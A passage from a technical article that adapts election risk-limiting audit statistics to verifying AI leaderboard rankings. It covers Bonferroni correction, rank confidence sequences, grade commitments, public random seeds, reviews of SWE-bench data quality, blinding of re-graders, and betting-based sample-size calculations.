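The argument works for any number of claims, even though all the tests use the same sample. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) extends it to several contests at once, provided that officials count every ballot unless every winner has passed the test against every loser. The equivalent for a leaderboard is to re-grade every output if even one claim remains unconfirmed. Combining claims therefore adds work, because the audit must continue until every claim is confirmed or every output has been re-graded.

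### Publishing whichever claims pass

The protection disappears if the auditor publishes only the claims that pass. Suppose all 19 neighbouring pairs in a 20-model table are in the wrong order or tied. Each claim then has up to a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of publishing at least one false claim could reach about 62%. With the worst possible dependence between them, it could reach 95%.

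The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the risk limit by the number of claims. With 19 claims and an overall limit of 5%, each claim must pass at a limit of about 0.26%.

A correction is also necessary if the sample decides which model to name. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find the winner of an election while keeping some ballots secret, so there is no reported winner to check. The method tests every candidate against every other and names the one that beats all its rivals. With ten candidates, the probability of naming the wrong winner can reach nine times the error limit on each test, because any of the other nine might wrongly appear to beat the true winner. An auditor who re-grades a sample and then announces whichever model comes out ahead multiplies the risk of error in the same way.

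Risk adds up in this way whenever one false pass is enough to mislead. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) describes a multi-stage count with nine chances for such a false pass, where the total risk can again reach nine times the individual limit. It also notes that untested comparisons add no risk. An auditor can therefore keep the correction small by deciding in advance to test only the few pairs that readers care about.

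An auditor can publish partial results without correcting for multiple tests. Before drawing the sample, the auditor lists the claims in order of importance, perhaps "P beats Q", then "Q beats R", then "R beats S". The auditor then publishes claims from the top of the list and stops at the first one that hasn't passed. A false claim can be published only if the first false claim on the list wrongly passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The drawback is that one near tie high on the list blocks every claim after it.

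### Rank confidence sequences

In September 2026, Khosravi and Huo introduced a more flexible method, rank confidence sequences. It reports as much of a ranking as the data support at any moment, and limits the chance that any of those reports is wrong. It requires that all the models be graded on the same items and that the items arrive in random order.

The method first measures the evidence for each ordered pair of models. For "P beats Q", it tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of their current wealth on P at every item. With a fraction of 0.25, an early item that only P gets right multiplies the wealth by about 1.25, and one that only Q gets right multiplies it by about 0.75. The best fraction depends on the gap between P and Q, which is unknown in advance, so the method averages the wealth of five gamblers who stake between 3%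 and 50%. If P is not really better than Q, this average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A separate group of gamblers bets on "Q beats P".

The method then considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight. Each ordering contradicts some of the bets. For example, the ordering Q, P, R contradicts "P beats Q", "R beats P" and "R beats Q". If that ordering were true, all three statements would be false, and the average wealth of the bets on them would probably stay low. Once the average reaches 20, the method permanently eliminates the ordering.

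The true ordering has at most a 5% chance of being eliminated. If it remains, anything that all the remaining orderings agree on must be true. Testing the many false orderings doesn't add to this risk, since eliminating a false ordering is never a mistake.

With three models, this method can certify a claim at a lower wealth than Bonferroni requires. There are six ordered pairs, so Bonferroni requires a wealth of 6 × 20 = 120 to certify any of them. Suppose "P beats R" has already reached 120. No ordering contradicts more than six bets, so this bet alone eliminates every ordering in which R ties or beats P. Only two of the remaining orderings contradict "P beats Q": the one with Q first, P second and R last, and the one with P and Q tied and R last. The tie contradicts four bets, so a wealth of 80 on "P beats Q" eliminates it even if the other three bets have zero wealth. That 80 also eliminates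 the ordering with Q first. If "P beats Q" had been the only claim, fixed in advance, a wealth of 20 would have been enough.

In practice the gain over Bonferroni is small. Among the eight best models on a real leaderboard, Khosravi and Huo certified 2% to 5% more pairs for most of the evaluation. Listing every ordering becomes impractical beyond about eight models, so they provide a faster approximation and an exact method based on integer programming for larger tables.

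The certified pairs form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. The method derives three kinds of statement from it:

- **Rank sets.** A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models certified above it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number certified below it. In a table of 20, a model with two certified above it and 12 below it ranks somewhere from third to eighth.
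- **Top-k sets.** A model is certainly in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and certainly outside if its best possible rank is worse than k. The others remain undecided.
- **Tiers.** A model's tier is one plus the length of the longest chain of certified wins leading down to it. A model in tier 3 therefore ranks third or worse.

Readers can easily misunderstand tiers. If the only certified result among models P, Q and R is that P beats Q, then P and R are in tier 1 and Q is in tier 2, even though R is not certified to beat Q. R is in tier 1 only because no model is certified to beat it.

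### What repeated checking does to ordinary intervals

Conventional confidence intervals for ranks assume that someone chooses the number of items in advance and computes the intervals once. An auditor who checks after each batch and stops when the order looks clear violates that assumption. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times over 2,000 items. Conventional intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% of runs with one standard test and 51% with another. Rank confidence sequences did so in 1.6% of runs. With a single check at a planned point, the conventional rates were only 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated checking caused the extra errors.

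Six exactly equal models are close to the worst case. When the smallest gaps were 0.4 percentage points instead of zero, the two conventional methods erred in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs. On real data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the gaps between the top 20 models are mostly nonzero, repeated checking produced errors in at most 4% of runs, excluding one test unsuited to the benchmark's fractional scores. But an auditor can't know beforehand how close the models are, and close models are the usual reason for an audit.

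The same data show how slowly a partial order fills in at the top of a table. The figures are the share of correctly ordered pairs that the method had certified halfway through each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items | Top 20 models | All 395 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% |
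| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% |

A re-grading audit could use this method by treating each re-grade as a newly revealed grade. That would be a polling audit, and judging by the figures, it would probably work poorly for leading models on a small benchmark. After re-grading half of ARC-Challenge, an auditor could conclude almost nothing about the order of the top 20. The proof holds however the wealth for each pair is produced, as long as that wealth is unlikely to grow large when the claim is false. An auditor could therefore use the evidence from a comparison audit instead, which should require far fewer re-grades when the recorded grades are mostly right. Khosravi and Huo used only recorded grades and tried neither version.

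### Doubt that re-grading cannot remove

All these claims are about the benchmark's own items, so they don't account for the uncertainty that comes from sampling those items. Two 2026 studies found that this uncertainty is large near the top of leaderboards, even if every grade is right.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of a noisy contest to owe part of its score to luck. They used a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, in which two models tied for first at 79.2%. They drew thousands of random samples of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were about 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score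 had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The top positions were uncertain too. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed model did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues define a tier differently from Khosravi and Huo, as a group of models whose plausible ranks overlap. They put 13 models in the leading tier at 80% confidence, and at 95% it has 24. Each sample contained only 268 tasks, so the order probably varied more than it would on a fresh set of 500. Even so, the leading tier contained more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks in the study.

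*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimates how often the reported winner is truly the best model. In simulations calibrated to six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners that contains the true best model with 95% confidence. For these tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models.

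The choice of subjects also makes a ranking less certain. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that the order of models varies substantially between the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many fields. They argue in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) that the usual ways of combining tasks into one ranking overlook this variation.

Xu and colleagues took the published grades as given, so a perfect re-grade that confirmed them all would leave their 13-model tier unchanged. Suppose a full re-grade confirms that P alone is right on 40 items and Q alone on 30. The pairwise claim that P outscores Q on this benchmark is then certainly true, but the claim that P would lead across all items of this kind remains unconfirmed. Under the betting method, confirming that claim at a 5% limit requires turning one unit into 20. Even a gambler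 who chose the best fraction to stake with hindsight would have ended with only about two. A benchmark with the same proportions would need roughly 2,100 items to reach 20.

An auditor should word the claim as "P outscores Q on these 500 items", because a re-grade cannot establish the broader claim that "P is better than Q". If readers need the broader claim, the maintainers can publish an estimate of item-sampling uncertainty beside the audit result.

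### Choosing the weakest claim that is useful

Stronger claims usually take more re-grading to confirm, and testing them is more likely to end in a full re-grade. The auditor should start with the decision readers have to make and test only the claims that decision requires.

Few decisions depend on the whole order, and one near tie anywhere in the table can prevent an auditor from confirming it. A company choosing between models P and Q needs only the claim that one ranks above the other. A company shortlisting three models needs only the top three, in any order. A developer announcing the best score to date needs the claim that its model ranks first.

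Sometimes the useful claim isn't about who leads. If Q is much cheaper than P, a buyer may only want to know that Q is less than five percentage points behind. Blom and colleagues' recipe turns this into a score as well:

A = (grade of Q − grade of P + 1) / 1.9

The mean is greater than 1/2 exactly when P's lead is less than five points, or 25 items. P's recorded lead is 10 items, so this claim is false only if grading errors understated the lead by a net 15 items or more. "P leads Q" is false if they overstated it by a net 10 items or more. The claim that P's lead is less than five points therefore has more room for error and would normally take fewer re-grades to confirm.

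The recorded scores can also show which set of leaders is easiest to confirm. On the SWE-bench Verified snapshot, the top two models each solved 396 tasks, the third solved 394, the fourth 387, and the next three 384 each. The tie rules out a claim that one model leads. The top two are ahead of the next model by two tasks, the top three by seven, and the top four by three. If a shortlist of three is as useful to readers as one of two or four, it is the best choice, even though it involves 510 pairwise claims among the 173 models, compared with 342 for the top two.

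Choosing a claim this way does not weaken the guarantee, as long as the auditor chooses before drawing the random sample. The recorded grades and the re-grades that a full examination would produce are already fixed by then. An auditor who looks at some re-grades first and then picks the claim they seem to support is publishing whichever claim passes, and needs the correction.

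## Fixing the records and drawing the sample

A random sample is good evidence only if nobody can change the records after learning which items are in it. Once the auditor has written down the claim and the risk limit, five steps come before any re-grading:

1. Store every model's output on every item.
2. Publish the recorded grades, or commit to them in a way that exposes later changes.
3. Check that those grades reproduce the leaderboard.
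4. List every item in the benchmark.
5. Draw a random seed in public and use it to choose the sample.

Election officials already work this way. Applying the same sequence to a leaderboard is an adaptation.

### Keeping the outputs

The stored outputs must be the ones the models produced. If a developer can swap a wrong answer for a right one before the audit, even a full re-grade could confirm the wrong order.

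Elections have the same weak point. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) calls for a compliance audit, which separately checks that officials followed the procedures that protect the paper ballots. In Colorado, those procedures include sealed containers and a log of everyone who handled them. If officials cannot show that they followed the procedures, Benaloh and colleagues would have them declare no winner and rerun the election. Stark similarly argues that without a trustworthy paper trail, an audit cannot limit the risk of certifying a wrong outcome.

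In a compliance audit of a leaderboard, an auditor would ask who ran the models, where the outputs went and who could edit them. Maintainers who run every model themselves can answer these questions easily. If developers run their own models and send in the outputs, the auditor can confirm only that the grades fit the submitted outputs.

Maintainers also need to store the exact version of each model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that only 61 of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified carried a single usable model tag. For the rest, readers might not know exactly which models were ranked, even if an audit confirmed the order.

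### Committing to the grades

Suppose the maintainers learn that item 217 is in the sample and quietly correct its recorded grade. The auditor finds no error there and wrongly takes this as evidence that the other grades are accurate. Publishing all the grades before the draw prevents this, because anyone can keep a copy and compare it with the grades used in the audit.

If the grades must stay secret, the maintainers can publish a hash instead. A hash is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. One hash can cover the whole results file, but checking it requires revealing the whole file. With one hash per item, the maintainers can reveal only the sampled items.

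Hashing alone doesn't hide a grade of 0 or 1, because anyone can hash both values and see which one matches. Benaloh and colleagues use hashes to hide which ballot each machine record belongs to, and they prevent this kind of guessing by adding a salt, a random number of at least 128 bits that officials keep secret until they reveal the record. Leaderboard maintainers could use salted hashes to hide an item's text, outputs and grades.

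### Checking the totals and the item list

The committed grades must be the ones used to compute the published table, so P's must add up to 340 and Q's to 330. Otherwise the maintainers could commit to a corrected file while leaving the old ranking online. In the SOBA procedure, officials count the whole contest by hand if the machine records give a different winner from the reported one.

The list of items to sample from should come from somewhere other than the grader's results file. If the grading software crashed on 20 items and left them out, an auditor who sampled from its results could never draw them. Election officials use a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to keep the manifest independently of the voting system and to check that it matches the number of machine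 records. In Humboldt County, California, a project that rescanned the ballots from the November 2008 election found that the official software had silently dropped an entire batch.

Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, warn that manifest errors about as large as the margin of victory can invalidate an audit. P leads by 10 items, so about ten missing items could invalidate the re-grading. They estimate that preparing the manifest takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states at moderate margins. Most benchmarks already have a list of items, and comparing it with the results file should take minutes.

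The auditor should also check that no identifier appears twice. If two items share one, a search for the stored output may return the same file both times, and the auditor will miss the other file.

### Drawing the seed

The seed is a number that starts a random-number program. The same seed and program always give the same sample, so anyone can repeat the draw. In Colorado, counties upload their hashed records by the tenth day after the election, and the public dice roll follows on the thirteenth.

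If the maintainers knew the seed before committing to the grades, they could correct just the items it selects. The seed must also be drawn only once. Suppose that 11 of P's solo successes are wrong and the auditor samples 50 of the 500 items. About 31% of possible samples contain none of the 11, so someone who could try seeds in private would need about three attempts to find such a sample. The auditor must also fix the program and the order of the item list beforehand, because changing either changes the sample.

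Maintainers who cannot hold a public meeting could name a future lottery draw and use its digits to select the sample. The simplest design gives every item the same chance of selection, though an auditor can favour some items if they set the chances before selecting the sample.

### What a non-random check can miss

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because the 138 were not drawn at random, an auditor can't assume that this rate holds for all 500. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which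 the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

This is strong evidence that the tests reject correct solutions, but much weaker evidence of how often they accept wrong ones. A test that passes faulty code makes a problem look easy, so o3 would probably have passed such a problem consistently, and the problem would have been among the 362 that the engineers did not review.

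Suppose this had happened on P and Q's benchmark, and all 11 wrong outputs among P's solo successes were in the 362 unreviewed items. The review would have missed them all, although together they reverse the models' order. A random sample of 138 items would miss all 11 only about 3% of the time.

The 82 faulty problems don't show whether the leaderboard's order is right either, because OpenAI does not report whether the strict tests hurt some ranked models more than others. It did find that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes that named a parameter the tests required but the description omitted. Re-grading could credit rivals that solved such a problem another way, but it would not lower the score of a model that had memorized the answer, since the answer is still correct.

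*SWE-ABS* (2026) has the opposite limitation. It can reveal wrongly accepted patches (the code changes that agents submit) but not wrongly rejected ones, because its researchers ran their stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified only on patches that had already passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of those rejections may be mistakes. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests depended on details of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before the final count.

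### Later audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second review, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

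This review covered weak tests as well as strict ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both figures omit any weak tests the filter missed.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's February announcement, describes a check of 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, done with help from Anthropic's Claude. The most common problem was tests that were too lenient. The check was of tasks rather than model outputs, so it cannot show which models benefited from the lenient tests.

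The company Datacurve went further by checking individual patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a judge model assess the results. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If those rates were the same for every model, the formula for judge errors implies that a true gap of 2 points between two models would appear as about 1.35 points. But the reported rates combine all ten configurations, so they don't show whether the errors favour particular models. The sample is also small, and the judge model may be wrong.

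### Why the auditor doesn't run the models again

Datacurve graded new patches, so its results can indicate how reliable the tests are but not which published leaderboard grades are wrong. A model often produces different outputs when it attempts the same item twice. If P succeeded originally and fails on a new run, the auditor can't tell whether the original grade was wrong or P did worse this time.

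Two runs of the same model can easily differ by more than a small gap between models. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which developers had submitted the same model to SWE-bench Verified more than once with the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The scores differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 items out of 500. The median, 27, is nearly three times P's lead. Some of this variation probably comes from changes to the scaffold between submissions, especially in the largest case, so chance alone may have a smaller effect.

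Running stored code against better tests still counts as re-grading, because the code is unchanged. Running the model again can show whether a result is repeatable, but that is a separate question.

### Counting missing outputs

If a sampled item's output is missing, the auditor must not replace the item with another random one, because then anyone could hide an error by deleting a file. Even accidental losses may not be random, since a crashed run is more likely to leave an incomplete log.

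Election auditors assume the worst. Benaloh and colleagues treat a missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up, and Stark proves that the risk limit still holds under this kind of rule, provided that officials know the maximum number of ballots. For the claim that P beats Q, the least favourable assumption is that any missing output from P was wrong and any missing output from Q was right:

| Recorded grades | Missing output | Re-grades the auditor uses | Overstatement |
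|---|---|---|---|
| P right, Q wrong | P's | P wrong (assumed), Q wrong | 1 |
| P right, Q wrong | Both | P wrong, Q right (both assumed) | 2 |
| Both wrong | Q's | P wrong, Q right (assumed) | 1 |
| Both right | Q's | P right, Q right (assumed) | 0 |

A few missing files can make it impossible to confirm a narrow lead. Suppose the maintainers have lost both models' outputs on five of P's 40 solo successes. Even if every other grade is correct, a full re-grade under this rule leaves P and Q tied at 35 solo successes each.

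An empty answer is different from a missing one. If a log shows that Q ran out of time without answering, Q's answer is empty and remains graded as wrong. SWE-bench's displayed score also counts a missing verdict as a failure, but if no log explains why Q's verdict is missing, an auditor testing P's lead over Q must assume that Q succeeded.

### Private tests, deleted logs and lost environments

Maintainers often keep test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. To make an audit possible, they can publish a salted hash of each item and its outputs and grades before the draw. They then show each item the seed selects, with its outputs and grades, to an auditor who has agreed to keep the item confidential, and the auditor checks everything against the hash. Outsiders can verify the draw but have to trust the auditor's re-grades. If the audit ends in a full re-grade, the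 auditor will see every item.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes keeping an exam sealed until the models have taken it, then releasing the tasks, scoring scripts and a record of each run. If the organisers can't release detailed logs, the paper recommends publishing totals such as error and timeout counts. These totals can help reveal a faulty run, but nobody can re-grade an answer from them.

The result of an agent's task may exist only in the environment where the agent worked. If an agent books a hotel room on a live website, the booking may be gone a month later. Maintainers can save the final state of the environment, such as its files and database. If only a log of the agent's actions survives, the auditor can grade the runs whose results are clear from the log and treat the others as missing. Repeating the logged actions could produce a different result if the website has changed.

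If the maintainers have deleted most of the logs, neither a sample nor a full re-grade can confirm the order of models with close scores. Their best option is to run the models again, save everything, publish a new table and have that audited.

### Which leaderboards publish enough

An outsider who wants to run a comparison audit needs the recorded grade and the stored output for every item. SWE-bench comes close to providing both. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues could retrieve official verdicts on each item for 254 submissions across four versions of the benchmark. These show that the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified each solved 378 items, including 18 that the other did not. But on the version with images, 10 of 22 submissions gave only a total, which rules out a comparison audit. For SWE-bench Pro, outsiders can work only with the 731 public tasks. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*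 lists another 858 held-out tasks, whose results the maintainers never publish, and 276 private ones with a separate leaderboard.

Elsewhere, item-level data is unavailable for many benchmarks, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators routinely discard such data after computing the averages. It adds that some large repositories do release the data, but in inconsistent formats. The paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, built partly by converting records from HELM, an existing evaluation project. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format that links each overall score to a record for every item.

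An auditor still needs to check a shared archive's totals against the published table, because the archived responses may come from a different run. In that case, the auditor would be re-grading the wrong outputs.

### Hiding information from the re-graders

Re-graders should not know which model produced an output, what grade was recorded for it, or which model is ahead. If they know the model, they may give a well-known one the benefit of the doubt. If they see the recorded grade, they may tend to agree with it, which would hide errors and make it easier to confirm a wrong order. If they know the standings, they know which verdicts would let them finish sooner.

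Colorado's audit boards report their reading of each ballot before the state compares it with the machine's record. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, engineers also judged each task before seeing the automated analysis. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them. If the engineers knew how OpenAI had chosen the tasks, they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have helped measure this effect.

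Software can remove the model names from P's and Q's outputs, label each output with a random code and shuffle them all together. Re-graders then submit their final grades before anyone compares them with the recorded ones. Someone other than the re-graders should track the evidence and decide whether to draw more items. These precautions guard against favouritism, but re-graders can still make mistakes.

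Removing names may not hide which model produced an output, because regular users of a model may recognise its style. To test for this, the auditor can ask re-graders to submit each grade and then guess which model produced the output. If they guess much better than chance, the auditor should say so when publishing the result.

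## Testing the sample and deciding when to stop

The auditor compares the re-graders' grades with the recorded ones and decides whether the sample is strong enough to confirm that P outscores Q. A sample with some errors may still be enough, but one without errors may be too small, because it can miss the few errors that would reverse a narrow lead. Election auditors use one well-established test for both cases. The figures for P and Q below are calculations, not results from a real audit.

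### How much error would erase the lead

P leads exactly when the pair score A (1 if only P is right, 0 if only Q is, and 1/2 otherwise) averages more than 1/2 over the re-grades of all the items. For each sampled item, the auditor calculates:

w = A from the recorded grades − A from the re-grades

This is the overstatement on the scale of A, which is half the number of items counted in the earlier tables. One wrong grade in P's favour makes w 1/2. If only P is right in the recorded grades and only Q is right in the re-grades, both grades were reversed and w is 1.

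The recorded average of A is (1 + v)/2, where v is the gap. Subtracting the average of w gives the re-graded average, so P leads exactly when w averages less than v/2. For P and Q, v is 0.02, so w must average less than 0.01, or total less than 5 over the 500 items. Five reversed items or ten single wrong grades in P's favour would erase the lead.

Stark rescales w so that the dividing line falls at 1/2 again:

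B = (1 − w) / (2 − v)

If w averages less than v/2, then 1 − w averages more than (2 − v)/2, and dividing by 2 − v gives an average above 1/2. The pairwise claim is therefore true exactly when the mean of B over all the items exceeds 1/2. Stark's SHANGRLA framework can then apply the same statistical tests to A in a polling audit and to B in a comparison audit.

With right-or-wrong grades, B can take five values. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More With Less*, list the equivalent five for a two-candidate election. For P and Q they are:

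| What the re-grades show | w | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both grades were reversed, to P's cost | −1 | 1.010 |
| One wrong grade hurt P | −1/2 | 0.758 |
| No net error | 0 | 0.505 |
| One wrong grade favoured P | 1/2 | 0.253 |
| Both grades were reversed, in P's favour | 1 | 0 |

"No net error" includes items on which the grader made the same mistake for both models. The limit of 1 on w is essential because, as Stark points out, without it one item could count for any amount, so a single extreme error could reverse the result, and no sample of reasonable size could rule that out.

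### A bet that the order is right

Spertus (2023), in *COBRA*, explains the test as a series of bets, like those in rank confidence sequences. The gambler again starts with one unit, and bets before each draw that B will be greater than 1/2. After the draw, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

1 + λ(B − 1/2)

The auditor chooses λ, the size of the bet, from 0 to 2. At λ = 2 the multiplier is 2B, so an item without errors multiplies the wealth by 1.0101 and an item with one wrong grade in P's favour multiplies it by 0.505. If P leads, B averages more than 1/2 and sensible bets increase the wealth over time, but if P doesn't lead, no bet increases the wealth on average. The auditor confirms the claim when the wealth reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

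This rule limits the risk because of Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, which implies that if P doesn't lead, the wealth has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose many gamblers make these bets, and each stops on reaching 20. Since no bet is better than fair, their average final wealth can't be more than one unit. If more than one in 20 of them reached 20, their wealth alone would bring the average above one, because nobody's wealth can be negative to offset it.

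The theorem covers the whole series of bets, so the auditor can check the wealth after every item without increasing the risk. The auditor can also change λ between items, but must set each bet before seeing the re-grade that decides it.

The reciprocal of the wealth measures the strength of the evidence. If the wealth is 13, its reciprocal is 0.077, so a gambler betting on a false claim would have had at most a 7.7% chance of ever reaching that wealth. Like the risk limit, this figure is not the chance that the order is wrong.

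### Sample sizes when the auditor finds no errors

If every sampled item is free of errors, the best bet in hindsight is the largest one. With λ at 2, Spertus gives the number of items needed as:

n = ln(1 / risk limit) / ln(2 / (2 − v)), rounded up

This assumes drawing with replacement, in which the auditor could draw the same item twice. On a short benchmark it is better to draw without replacement. The table gives both figures for a 5% risk limit:

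| Gap | With replacement | Without replacement, from 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 59 | 56 |
| 5 points | 119 | 106 |
| 2 points | 299 | 225 |
| 1 point | 598 | 349 |

The middle column is approximately 6 divided by the gap, so halving the gap doubles the number of outputs to re-grade. The risk limit matters less. For a two-point gap, tightening the limit from 10% to 1% raises the number from 230 to 459.

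Drawing without replacement helps because each error-free item leaves fewer items that could contain errors. If P doesn't lead, the 500 items must contain errors in P's favour equal to at least five reversals. After 100 error-free items, all of those errors must be in the other 400. The first error-free item multiplies the wealth by 500/495, or 1.010, and the 101st multiplies it by 400/395, or 1.013. A direct calculation gives the same result. If exactly five of the 500 items were reversed, a random sample of 224 would miss all five 5.04% of the time, and a sample of 225 would miss them 4.95% of the time.

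On a long benchmark this advantage almost disappears. Testing a two-point gap on 10,000 items requires re-grading 294 of them, or 3%, whereas for P and Q the auditor must re-grade at least 45% of the benchmark. Election audits can also need only a small sample. After the November 2024 election, officials in Larimer County checked 131 of 458,224 ballot cards at a 3% risk limit, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024). They found no discrepancies in the audited contests and needed only one round.

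If a statement combines several claims about which model ranks higher, the sample size depends mostly on the pair of models with the closest scores. Colorado's Secretary of State uses a similar rule for election audits, where the audited contest with the smallest margin determines how many ballot cards to examine. In the SWE-bench Verified snapshot described earlier, the top three models were at least seven tasks ahead of every other model. Confirming that top three would require re-grading 287 of the 500 tasks if the sample turned up no errors.

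### What errors in the sample cost

At the largest bet, one wrong grade in P's favour leaves the gambler with half the wealth that an error-free item would. Making up the loss takes another 69 error-free items, which raises the total from 299 to 368 when sampling with replacement. Without replacement, the error raises the total for P and Q from 225 to between 264 and 279, depending on when it is drawn. An error against P multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.5 and, with replacement, reduces the total by about 40 draws.

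A reversed item in P's favour is a much bigger problem. It has a B of 0, so the largest bet loses everything, and a gambler with nothing can't win anything back. Spertus says that such an audit stalls, because only a full count can then confirm the result. To avoid this, the auditor makes smaller bets. The next table shows how many items a two-point gap takes at three bet sizes, with replacement and a 5% risk limit:

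| Bet | No errors | One wrong grade favouring P | One reversed item favouring P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 299 | 368 | Stalls |
| Nine tenths of the largest | 332 | 398 | 587 |
| Half the largest | 595 | 653 | 734 |

Holding back a tenth of the largest bet protects the audit against a reversed item and adds little grading. For P and Q, when items are sampled without replacement, it raises the number of items needed from 225 to 242 if there are no errors. If the auditor finds one reversed item, the audit can still confirm P's lead after 364 to 385 items. Betting half the largest amount is too cautious unless the auditor expects several reversals.

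### Choosing the bet

Spertus derives the bet that makes the wealth grow fastest for a given rate of reversed items, leaving out other kinds of error. The formula simplifies to:

share of the largest bet = 1 − (expected rate of reversals / rate that would erase the lead)

If one model leads by two points, reversals on 1% of items would erase the lead. An auditor who expects one reversal in 1,000 items should bet 90% of the maximum, and one who expects one in 200 should bet 50%. A wrong guess about the reversal rate cannot raise the chance of confirming a false claim, but it can lead to a lot of unnecessary re-grading.

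Spertus simulated audits of 20,000 ballots with a five-point margin, in which machines had reversed 1% of the ballots and made smaller errors on another 0.1%. An auditor who knew these rates needed to check about 530 ballots on average. One who expected reversals on only 0.01% of ballots, and never changed the bet, needed to check about 13,700. Updating the expected rate as errors turned up reduced this to about 1,600. Splitting the starting stake among many different bets instead reduced it to about 900. Either of these last two methods is a better choice when an auditor doesn't know how reliable a grader is.

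Stark's ALPHA is the same betting test, but the auditor sets each bet indirectly, by choosing a number called η (eta):

λ = (η/μ − 1) / (u − μ)

Here μ is the average that the remaining items would have if the models were exactly tied, and u is the largest possible value. Setting η equal to μ means not betting, and setting it equal to u means making the largest bet. In a comparison audit without replacement, μ is 1/2 at the start. After each draw, the auditor recalculates it:

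μ = (N/2 − sum of the B values so far) / (number of items left)

N is the number of items in the benchmark. If μ ever falls below zero, a tie has become impossible and the claim is certainly true.

Stark suggests setting η to a running estimate of the average. The auditor starts with a guess and gives it the weight of, say, 100 earlier draws. Suppose a polling audit of P and Q starts with a guess of 0.51, and in the first 100 items only P is right on 9 and only Q is right on 5. A averages 0.52 over those items, so η becomes 0.515. Limits keep η above μ and no higher than u.

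This method can be far too cautious for a comparison audit. B averages only 0.505 for P and Q even with perfect grades. Setting η to 0.505 gives a λ of about 0.02, at which confirming the lead would take nearly 30,000 error-free draws with replacement, compared with 299 at the largest bet. Spertus found the same problem with a five-point margin, where bets designed for polling audits needed 4,559 ballots and the largest bet needed 119. In a comparison audit, η should therefore be close to u unless the auditor expects many errors.

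### Counting every mismatch as the worst case

A simpler comparison audit ignores the size and direction of errors. Ek and colleagues calculate the smallest number of records that would have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong, then test whether the number of mismatches is below that threshold. The threshold for P and Q is five, so the audit would confirm P's lead if it found strong evidence that fewer than five of the 500 items had any wrong grade.

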